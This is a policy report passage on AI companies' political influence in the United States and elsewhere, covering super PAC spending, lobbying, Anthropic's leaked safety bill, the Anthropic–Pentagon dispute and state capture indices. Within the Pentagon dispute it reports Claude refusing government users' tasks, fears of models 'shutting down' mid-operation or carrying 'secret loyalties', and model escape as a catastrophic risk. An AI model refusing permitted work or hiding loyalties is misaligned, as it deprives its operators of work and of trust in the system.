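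Leading the Future also made its spending harder to follow. It routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog complained that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. The network would have had less reason to hide where the money went if it had expected voters to like its message. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

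### Lobbyists and former officials

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were more concerned about other channels. In 15 of 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers take up and how they think about them. They named ordinary advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of the information officials receive in 9. The number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them.

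Lobbying costs much less than elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many other issues, reported $24.4 million. Leading the Future spent over four times as much on one primary as OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in all of 2024. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed and how much it spent, but not what it asked for or which clauses changed afterwards.

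Companies also hire former government officials. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll about two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. Hiring a former official for their knowledge and contacts is legitimate, but officials still in office may also treat a company more favorably if they hope to work there. The prospect of a job is the private benefit that turns influence into capture, and its effect is very hard to prove because nobody needs to make an offer.

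### The bill Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Outsiders rarely see a company's preferred wording for a law before legislators have adopted any of it.

Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the models, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill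 after a safety backlash*).

Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes four main criticisms:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Credit rating agencies, which the sellers of bonds paid, had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis.
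- The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.
- State legislatures and state courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

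Hashim also found parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as legal text. He said the thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever used the power, and he promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and finds it inadequate. He points out that under workplace safety law, which Cimino had compared to the draft, a court can stop a dangerous activity before hearing from the employer. He argues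 that a dangerous model calls for at least that power, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo.

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 had shut down Anthropic's best models worldwide without a hearing, so the company had good reason to want a judge involved. But that protection would also apply when the government's action was justified, which would make absorption harder in the United States, the country best placed to attempt it. Cimino said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers alone. If so, Washington could still repeat the June order.

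In December, Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His own public appeals to Congress have also been received coldly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

The episode falls short of state capture. Congress has not passed the draft, and nobody has reported that a legislator received anything for considering it. But it shows how a company could shape a law without spending much. Few congressional staff can write a workable definition of an imminent AI risk, so a company that gives them one settles many details before the debate starts. If Politico had not obtained the text, the draft might have reached a committee with little comment on its lack of a licence for evaluators.

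### Fifty states or one Congress

Congress can override state laws by setting a national rule, which is called preemption. AI companies say that 50 different sets of rules would slow them down and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They also have a political reason to want preemption. A company that wants no new rules can usually rely on 41 senators to block a federal bill, but it would have to win separately in every state where someone proposes a law. One act of Congress would end all those state contests, and the same 41 senators could then block its repeal.

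The AI industry has not yet obtained a federal law overriding state AI laws. In 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them.

States meanwhile passed laws that much of the industry had resisted. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act followed that December and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

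Opposition weakened some of these laws. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to it, and its successor, SB 53, was milder. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor negotiated changes before signing it, and the maximum fell to $1 million. Either fine is small for a company worth close to $1 trillion, but the cut came in private talks after the public vote.

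Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override large parts of all three state laws. If Congress replaces those laws with a weaker national one, the industry will still get most of what it wanted despite losing in the three states.

### Counting capture in news reports

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 ways the AI industry can influence regulation, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Pairs of researchers read 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and conduct that broke or stretched existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy. The most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

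The count of 249 instances does not measure the extent of capture, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. Many of the instances would count as capture only under a very broad definition. For example, the list includes a company that complains in public about unfair rules, although it has given nobody anything and may have had no effect.

The results also depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. The team collected 25 through its own discussions and 75 through a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group but only 3 percent of the second, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. Two people read and labelled each article. At first, they chose exactly the same labels for 21 of the 100 articles and had no label in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final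 set.

The Reuters articles also came from the months around the European Union's negotiations on its AI Act and three international summits between 2023 and 2025, so they reveal little about how Congress or American state legislatures work. A study of news reports can't count influence that no journalist has discovered. The most useful part of the study is its list of methods, which other researchers could apply to lobbying records and successive drafts of a bill.

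### Public attention and private influence

It is hard to tell how much voters punished candidates for taking the AI industry's money, because Republicans lost in many places that year. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. But by Rouhandeh's count, groups promoting AI spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so a national swing would have defeated many of their candidates even if nobody had mentioned AI. Donors also send money to allies who are at risk of losing, which makes the money look less effective than it is. A fairer test would compare Republicans who received AI money with Republicans in similar districts who did not.

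The ballot measures avoid most of these problems because people voted directly on the data centres. They are the best evidence that public opposition can defeat the industry when the question is clear.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) suggests this is only half of the pattern. He studied company takeover rules in several rich democracies and found that organised managers usually won when few voters were paying attention, but lost much of their advantage when an issue became prominent. The reduced fines in New York and Anthropic's promise to rewrite part of its draft within days of the leak both fit that account. But these are only two episodes, and anyone can claim that hidden influence explains a law they dislike. Researchers could test his account by comparing the first and final texts of AI bills. If Culpepper is right, companies should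 win more changes to technical clauses, such as those on who may evaluate a model, than to clauses that newspapers have covered.

AI legislation consists largely of technical clauses that few people will ever notice, such as one on whether a court may defer to an evaluator. By contrast, neighbours notice data centres because they are noisy and use a lot of water and electricity. A dominant firm could therefore lose every public fight over data centres and still write the rules for its models.

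Such a firm would also avoid the rivalry between AI companies seen in 2026. Leading the Future's donors and Anthropic funded opposing sides, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while much of the industry fought it. Rival money was not the only obstacle, since Graham lost in South Carolina with no reported Public First spending against her. But competing firms and their allies also give Congress competing advice. Critics could examine Anthropic's draft clause by clause because they could compare it with the FRONTIER Act. If one firm employed most of the people able to write such a bill, legislators might have only its version to work from.

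## United States: the presidency, contracts and coercion

A president can greatly help or harm a company without a vote in Congress. Presidential appointees award contracts, grant licences, drop lawsuits and decide which AI models the government uses. Congress supplies the money but seldom picks the supplier. A firm seeking such favours must persuade a few dozen officials at most, and sometimes only the president. Elon Musk and Anthropic both did business with Donald Trump's second administration and then fell out with it. Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, was back in favour within months, while Anthropic spent most of 2026 suing the government.

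### What Musk gained and risked

Musk spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the 2024 election. Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team that set out to cut federal spending and staff. Musk held the post as a "special government employee", a temporary status that let him keep running his companies. DOGE cut jobs at agencies that supervised those companies, including the road safety agency, which was investigating Tesla's driving software. The law bars federal employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own wealth, but the White House said Musk would judge for himself when to step aside.

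Musk's influence did not extend to the main tax bill of 2025, which ended a $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars. He attacked the bill soon after leaving the government that May, mainly because of the debt it would add, and Trump signed it anyway. In early June, Musk called for Trump's impeachment, Trump threatened to cut off his companies' federal contracts, and Tesla lost about $152 billion in market value in a day, according to *What did Musk get from Trump?* (thatnoisytrump.com, 2026). Fisman used similar share-price falls in Jakarta to estimate what a ruler's friendship was worth. Tesla's fall is harder to interpret, because Tesla sells little to the government and investors may have worried that its chief executive was distracted.

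Trump's threat proved hard to carry out. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. It was easier to punish Musk through appointments. Trump had withdrawn the nomination of Musk's friend Jared Isaacman to run NASA just before the quarrel became public, and renominated him in November, when relations had improved.

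Vice President JD Vance and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped to reconcile Trump and Musk. Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump and Musk* (2026) counts at least $10 billion in new contracts and grants for Musk's companies in the 17 months after the break. The fund, an advocacy group, also lists favourable decisions by 11 departments and 14 independent agencies. For example, the Pentagon awarded SpaceX contracts without competition, and the Justice Department argued that citizen groups could not sue one of Musk's companies over alleged environmental violations. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, appointed Musk to co-lead a three-person panel on how the military should prepare for future wars.

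Regulators also became more lenient toward Musk. Novaknown's *Musk Lost a $458m Bet on the Congress* (2026) reports that agencies dropped at least eight enforcement cases against his companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that Twitter's shareholders had lost at least $150 million because Musk disclosed his stake late, but it settled the case for $1.5 million, 1 percent of that estimate.

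The small settlement is better evidence of favouritism than the contracts, since SpaceX often wins contracts by being the cheapest supplier. But the administration cancelled cases against about 200 corporations, according to Public Citizen, the campaign group that counted the eight cases. To show that Musk's donations mattered, one would have to find that regulators dropped a larger share of cases against his companies than against companies whose owners gave nothing.

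Noah (2026), in *Elon Musk Made Off With $16 Billion of Taxpayer Money*, puts the return on Musk's political spending at 2,200 percent, which implies Musk spent roughly $700 million. Noah seems to count public money as profit, although SpaceX has to build rockets and satellites to earn most of what it receives. At a profit margin of 10 percent, $16 billion of sales would leave $1.6 billion. That is still more than twice what Musk spent, but SpaceX would have won some of those contracts without any donations.

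Federal law bars government contractors from giving money in federal elections. The ban covers the company that holds the contract but not its owner, so Musk could legally spend at least $458 million on the 2026 midterms, nearly six times what all the AI super PACs spent. The Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in those elections.

Most of what Musk gained is easier to reverse than a law. The government can normally cancel a federal contract at any time if it pays for the work already done, and a new administration could investigate his companies again. But it would be difficult to find someone else to do the work. SpaceX holds more than $8 billion in contracts for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system, and the Republican senator Kevin Cramer complained in October 2026 that the country was putting "too many eggs in one company's basket". Members of both parties have also called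 for an investigation into Musk's part in a recent slowdown of the Starlink connections that Ukraine's army uses.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic had much less federal business to lose. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The terms always forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons that kill without human involvement, and that surveillance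 law did not account for how much AI could work out about people.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to the armed forces and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

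Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. Both men allowed up to six months for the change, which suggests that some agencies could not stop using Claude immediately.

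Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." By then contractors were looking for substitutes, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the ban meant for them. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

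### Two courts, two answers

The government's first argument was technical. Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that it can't see, change or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. It then argued mainly that Anthropic couldn't be trusted, because it might build its own moral views into a model before delivery.

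That fear has some basis. Davidson and colleagues warn of much the same danger, which they call secret loyalties, and testing might not find them. But the danger applies to every developer, and a company that openly disputes two contract terms is an unlikely secret saboteur. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a stronger case for the Pentagon, arguing that a commander needs to know in advance what the equipment will do, and that a supplier that keeps control over some lawful uses makes this less certain.

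Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She based this partly on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. She also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond beforehand, and that the law Hegseth cited did not allow him to stop contractors from dealing with the company. Lin struck down the designation under that law and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

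On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 supply chain law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority cited Claude's refusal, more than once, of tasks from government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation then under way. The judges held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make an operation fail.

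Lin had interpreted some of the same facts differently. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude that the public health agency was using, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Trump had appointed both judges in the Washington majority. Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the dissenter, Karen Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Party loyalty may explain part of the split, but judges in general tend to defer to the military in wartime, and the war with Iran had begun on 28 February.

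The rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies may buy it and contractors may use it for their other customers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

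The Pentagon removed Anthropic as a supplier, but the company kept both restrictions. The government still wanted Anthropic's best work. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using its Mythos model in April, while Trump's lawyers were defending the ban.

### A share in the company

In June 2026 Trump described another way for the state to gain a hold on AI developers, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. White House officials had discussed the idea for over a year with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, proposed that week that the government take half of each leading developer, and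 Trump said their economic ideas "aren't that far apart". Anthropic stayed out of the plan, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

The government already owned shares in the chipmaker Intel and was due to receive some from IBM and other companies working on quantum computers, all in return for public money. But the leading AI developers can raise far larger sums from private investors, and no law provides for taking their shares, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

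On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had suggested that its rivals do the same. Reuters could not confirm the report, but *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) describes the events around it. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. Two days before the report, the government had lifted the order that made Anthropic shut down its best models. Both companies were preparing to go public, so they had good reason to want officials on their side. Neither OpenAI nor the White House seems to have announced a deal since.

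At OpenAI's valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $330 for each American household. The stake would not give the government control, because the other shareholders could easily outvote it. A small stake restrains a company only if it is a golden share, like the one in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto some plant closures.

The stake could also protect OpenAI. A safety law that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the fund more than $4 billion, and a president who had promised dividends would have to explain why they were falling. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict between owning a company and regulating it. If OpenAI alone gave shares, officials would have a reason to prefer it to Google or Anthropic when they awarded contracts. Equal stakes in every developer would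 remove that preference, but the government would still lose money from strict rules on the whole industry and from free open-weight models that drew customers away.

The 50 percent stake in Sanders's proposal would let the government choose the directors, which would be absorption. As half-owner, the government would also bear half the cost of any fine it imposed on the firm. A donation of 5 percent would not in itself be state capture, since the benefit would go to the public. It would come closer to capture if the president could choose the fund's managers or schedule its payments just before an election.

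### Powers to compel or take over

The executive already has several ways to control a developer without owning shares in it.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Contract termination | The government stops buying | It must pay for work already done and may not punish speech |
| Supply chain exclusion | The Pentagon bars a supplier from sensitive systems | Two courts disagree about how far this reaches |
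| Export controls | The Commerce Department cuts off foreign users | Americans may keep using the model |
| Defense Production Act | Government orders come before other customers' orders | Nobody knows whether it could override a developer's terms of use |
| Seizure | The government runs or owns the company | The president needs authority from Congress, and taking ownership requires fair payment |

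The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but never did. The military version of Claude already existed, and Anthropic enforced its two restrictions only through the contract, so the Pentagon would have been demanding the same product on different terms. The act's regulations generally let a company refuse an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were such terms. The government could have replied that a wartime law would be useless if suppliers could decide what the army did with their goods.

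Outright seizure has a clearer history. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that he had no authority to seize them, and he returned them. Woodrow Wilson had more success when he seized the railways in December 1917, because Congress had passed a law in 1916 letting the president take control of transport in wartime. The government ran the railways until 1920.

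A president who wanted to take over an AI company would therefore be much safer with Congress's support, which would probably be easiest to get during a war. Buying a developer worth close to $1 trillion would cost about as much as a year of defence spending. Exclusions and export bans cost the government almost nothing, which may be why this administration has preferred them.

### Bargains with one president

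Dealing with Trump has been somewhat like dealing with a personalist ruler. Musk's position collapsed and recovered as Trump's opinion of him changed, as might have happened to one of Suharto's cronies. OpenAI delayed a model because officials asked it to, apparently without a formal order. A company that needs export licences, contracts and permission to sell shares can hardly refuse such a request.

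Falling out with the president has been far less dangerous in the United States than it was for Khodorkovsky in Russia. Musk called for Trump's impeachment but kept his companies and most of his contracts. Anthropic won one of its lawsuits, and its value approached $1 trillion.

The courts explain part of that difference. Lin suspended the ban on Anthropic within four weeks, long before her final judgment. A small company that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income might have given in before the suspension. Other companies also helped, though selectively. Industry Trade Associations (2026) supported Anthropic in the Washington case, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, because other suppliers could be blacklisted next. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

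Elections limit how long a president's favour is worth having. Trump must leave office in January 2029, and his successor could cancel contracts and revive old investigations. Congressional committees led by Democrats can question Musk under oath from January 2027, although they can't end SpaceX's contracts by themselves. Musk's midterm money reportedly all went to Republicans, so it gives him little protection against a Democratic president. A more cautious firm would support both parties, or make itself so useful that neither could drop it.

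Being hard to replace may have protected SpaceX more than Musk's donations did. In July 2025 the Pentagon had given OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements as large as Anthropic's, so it could replace Claude within months, while no company could take over SpaceX's launches that quickly. But Musk had also given Trump's party hundreds of millions of dollars, and Anthropic had campaigned for regulation that Trump opposed. Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations. If another company matched SpaceX's rockets and a president still spared SpaceX after a quarrel, the donations would look more important.

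At their meeting in February, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If Claude had been the only model good enough for the war that began four days later, Hegseth would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or invoke the Defense Production Act without knowing whether the courts would allow it.

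## What cross-country measures show about regime type

The countries examined so far drew attention because of striking events, so they may not be typical. The broadest check is Daniel Kaufmann's State Capture Index, which covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022. Scores differ widely among democracies, but the index is much less useful for autocracies because it gives high scores both to states that firms control and to states whose rulers control the firms.

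### How the index works

Kaufmann combined 19 indicators. Eleven are expert ratings from V-Dem, the democracy research project. Four come from the Worldwide Governance Indicators, which pool surveys and ratings from more than 30 organisations. The other four measure the income and wealth of the richest 1 percent and 0.1 percent. He averaged each indicator over three-year periods and grouped the indicators into three components.

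| Component | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Rule of law | Corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media; lack of independence of the highest court |
| Political access and policy | How far wealth determines political power; disclosure of campaign donations; vote buying; spending on favoured groups; how far leaders consult others and justify their policies |
| Enabling environment | Weak accountability, regulation, rule of law and control of corruption; concentration of income and wealth |

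Each component ranks countries from 0 (least capture) to 100 (most), and the index is the average of the three ranks. A country that scores 30, 80 and 70 on the components has the same index, 60, as one that scores 90, 40 and 50, but a firm would need a different strategy in each. The first country has fairly clean courts, but the rich dominate its politics. In the second, the courts are corrupt or obedient, though wealth buys less political power.

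Kaufmann warns that differences of less than about 5 to 8 points mean little. His results for several countries discussed earlier are as follows.

| Country | State Capture Index, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Rose to 90, a level that only a handful of countries match |
| Ukraine | Very high in the 1990s, lower over the last decade |
| Hungary | Rose substantially |
| China | Rose |
| United States | Rose, most sharply after 2017, then fell slightly; always below 40 |
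| Norway | Very low |

The Russian score and the Chinese trend appear in The Economist's *State capture is a growing threat. Reversing it is hard* (2025). The American ceiling appears in Kaufmann's lecture slides, *From Corruption to Governance to the 'Elephant in the Room'* (2025).

### High capture in clean countries

Kaufmann also ranked the same countries on ordinary corruption. In 78 of the 172, the capture and corruption ranks differed by at least 10 points. Among richer countries, Kaufmann found that capture exceeded corruption by an especially wide margin in the United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands scored low on both measures, while corruption was a bigger problem than capture in Greece and Slovakia.

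This fits the idea that firms in countries with working courts prefer to change the law rather than break it. But the timing of the American increase suggests that the index responded more to how a president behaved than to how much companies spent. Kaufmann links the sharp rise after 2017 to Donald Trump's first presidency and the later dip to its end. Super PACs had existed since 2010 and kept spending after Trump left office, so if corporate money had driven the score, it should not have fallen when the president changed.

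The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang makes a narrower comparison, closer to what firms do, by separating "access money", the rewards businesspeople give powerful officials for valuable privileges, from cruder forms of corruption such as petty bribery and theft. Ang (2024) found that the United States was less corrupt than China overall, but that the gap was smallest for access money. China scored worse on bribes passed through politicians' personal networks, while the United States scored worse on regulatory capture through lobbying and on the "revolving door", through which officials move to jobs in the industries they oversee. An AI firm might therefore find influence about as easy to buy in the United States as in China, though the Chinese Communist Party could later take that influence away.

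### When the ruler is the captor

Kaufmann distinguishes capture of the state, by firms and other outsiders, from capture by the state, in which a ruler bends the rules for private benefit. His index includes both, and he accepts that autocracies score high partly because of how he built it.

Russia shows how misleading the index can be as a measure of firms' power. The country's score rose (worsened) as Vladimir Putin subdued the magnates and concentrated power in himself, even though firms were losing control of the state. By this report's definitions, much of that increase is absorption. A score of 90 is good evidence that Russia's rules serve a few people, but it doesn't mean an AI developer could easily become one of them.

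The index also can't be used to test whether democracy protects against capture. Its components include accountability and independent courts, so democracies would tend to score better even if democracy had no effect on firms.

Some of the ingredients do come closer to firms' influence:

- How far political power follows wealth makes up about a twelfth of the total score.
- Disclosure of campaign donations makes up about a twenty-fourth.
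- Corruption in the legislature makes up about a fifteenth. V-Dem asks its experts to consider, among other things, whether legislators do favours for firms in the hope of a later job.

Together these three account for less than a fifth of the index, but a researcher ranking countries by their exposure to a dominant firm would do better to start with them than with the overall score. The inequality figures, another sixth of the index, measure how rich the people at the top are but not what they do with their money, so a ruling family's fortune counts the same as a technology founder's.

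### Companies with politicians in charge

The economist Mara Faccio looked up who ran and owned companies instead of using ratings. She counted a firm as connected if a top officer, or a shareholder with at least 10 percent of the votes, was a member of parliament, a minister or the head of state, or was close to a top official or a party. According to *Vanderbilt study shows strong ties between companies and politicians worldwide* (2003), she found 541 such firms among more than 20,000 in 47 countries. They made up almost 3 percent of listed companies but close to 8 percent of the world's stock market value.

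Connected firms accounted for about 87 percent of market value in Russia, 42 percent in Thailand, 39 percent in Britain and 5 percent in the United States. Britain's figure is high partly because members of the House of Lords counted as members of parliament. An early version of the study, *Politically connected firms* (2002), classified the oil company BP as connected because its chief executive, Lord Browne, sat in the Lords. A single peer has little power over oil policy, so the British figure overstates the influence of business.

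In other cases the method misses influence. Lee Jae-yong bribed a South Korean president without holding office. A company that pays for lobbyists and super PACs doesn't count as connected either, which helps explain why the American share is so low.

Faccio (2006), in *Politically Connected Firms*, reports that a company's value rose roughly 2 percent when its officers or large shareholders entered politics. That is much smaller than the 23-point gap that Fisman estimated for Suharto's closest associates, but a seat in parliament is also worth much less to a company than close ties to a dictator. In the paper's 2002 version, the gain appeared only in highly corrupt countries, so investors elsewhere apparently expected little benefit from having a director in parliament.

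Political connections seem to protect weak companies. *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts* (Faccio, Masulis and McConnell, 2006) followed 450 connected firms in 35 countries from 1997 to 2002. Governments were more likely to bail out these firms than similar unconnected ones, and the connected firms they bailed out later performed worse than other bailed-out firms. *The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms* (Faccio, 2007) found that connected firms had more debt and larger market shares but poorer accounting results. A politically connected AI developer might likewise keep its position after a rival built better models.

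### Asking executives in 104 countries

Kaufmann helped write questions on bribery and legal influence for the World Economic Forum's 2004 survey of business executives in 104 countries. He and the economist Pedro Vicente used the answers to test their model, in which elites that must deceive the public rely on legal corruption rather than bribes. The model predicts that greater wealth, equality and accountability move a country away from illegal corruption and eventually from both kinds.

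The answers generally fitted the model, but the evidence compares countries at one time, so it does not show that any country replaced bribery with lobbying as it became more accountable. Nobody could follow the same countries for long because the Forum later dropped the questions.

As in the 1999 survey of post-communist managers, executives in autocracies may have kept quiet, whereas American ones can complain about lobbying safely.

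### What might protect a democracy

The evidence that limits on campaign money protect against capture is mixed. Britain caps parties' campaign spending and bans political advertising on television, yet the gap between its scores for capture and ordinary corruption is one of the widest. Chile banned company donations in 2016, and its score barely changed. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have long had no limit on the size of donations, though their parties receive generous public funding. Public funding may matter more than caps on donations. The Nordic countries also have less inequality and more trusted institutions, so party funding may explain only part of the difference.

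Cross-country evidence best supports rules on officials' own business interests. Faccio found fewer politically connected firms in countries that set more limits on what officials may do. But those countries may already have had more honest politicians, who were willing to pass such rules.

A professional civil service can resist a captor, but a determined leader can dismantle it. Just Security's *Is the U.S. Becoming a Captured State?* describes how more than 2,000 experienced staff at South Africa's tax agency lost their jobs or quit under pressure during the presidency of Jacob Zuma, whom the Gupta family of businessmen had won over. The article also says that the US Justice Department's office for prosecuting corrupt officials reportedly shrank from 30 lawyers to five. A ministry that lost its technical staff this way would have to rely on its AI supplier to explain what the supplier's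 models did.

Kaufmann's slides report that, in a sample of 135 emerging economies, countries with a freer press control corruption better. The correlation may understate how much a free press helps, because journalists also expose scandals that make experts rate a country as more corrupt. More direct evidence comes from South Africa, where Ismail says journalists and civic groups were pivotal in stopping a nuclear power deal with Russia that would have left the country with unsustainable debt.

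Strong parties can protect a captor or remove one. Zuma survived six motions of no confidence because legislators from his party, the African National Congress, stayed loyal, but the party forced him out in 2018. A firm has fewer people to win over when a party is disciplined, because party leaders can deliver everyone's votes. But candidates in such parties depend less on outside donors than American candidates do. No cross-country study yet shows which effect is larger.

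### Lobbying in Brussels

The European Union has nothing like a super PAC, so it offers a test of what AI firms can achieve without American-style campaign finance. A law normally needs the support of the European Parliament and of governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. But only the European Commission can propose most laws, so a company that persuades the Commission can get its request onto the agenda.

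The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and most of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 several dozen European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed delaying the rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026 Parliament and the member governments agreed to a delay.

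The companies got much of what they asked for, but their lobbying was not the only possible cause. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, the American government was also pressing for looser rules, and many European politicians feared falling behind economically. Nobody has shown that an official received a private benefit, which state capture would require.

It also helped frontier developers less than it helped companies that build AI into other products or use it to make decisions about people. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, had applied since August 2025, and the EU did not suspend them. Mistral had tried to weaken those duties in 2023 with help from Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules with codes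 of conduct, but the final law kept binding rules.

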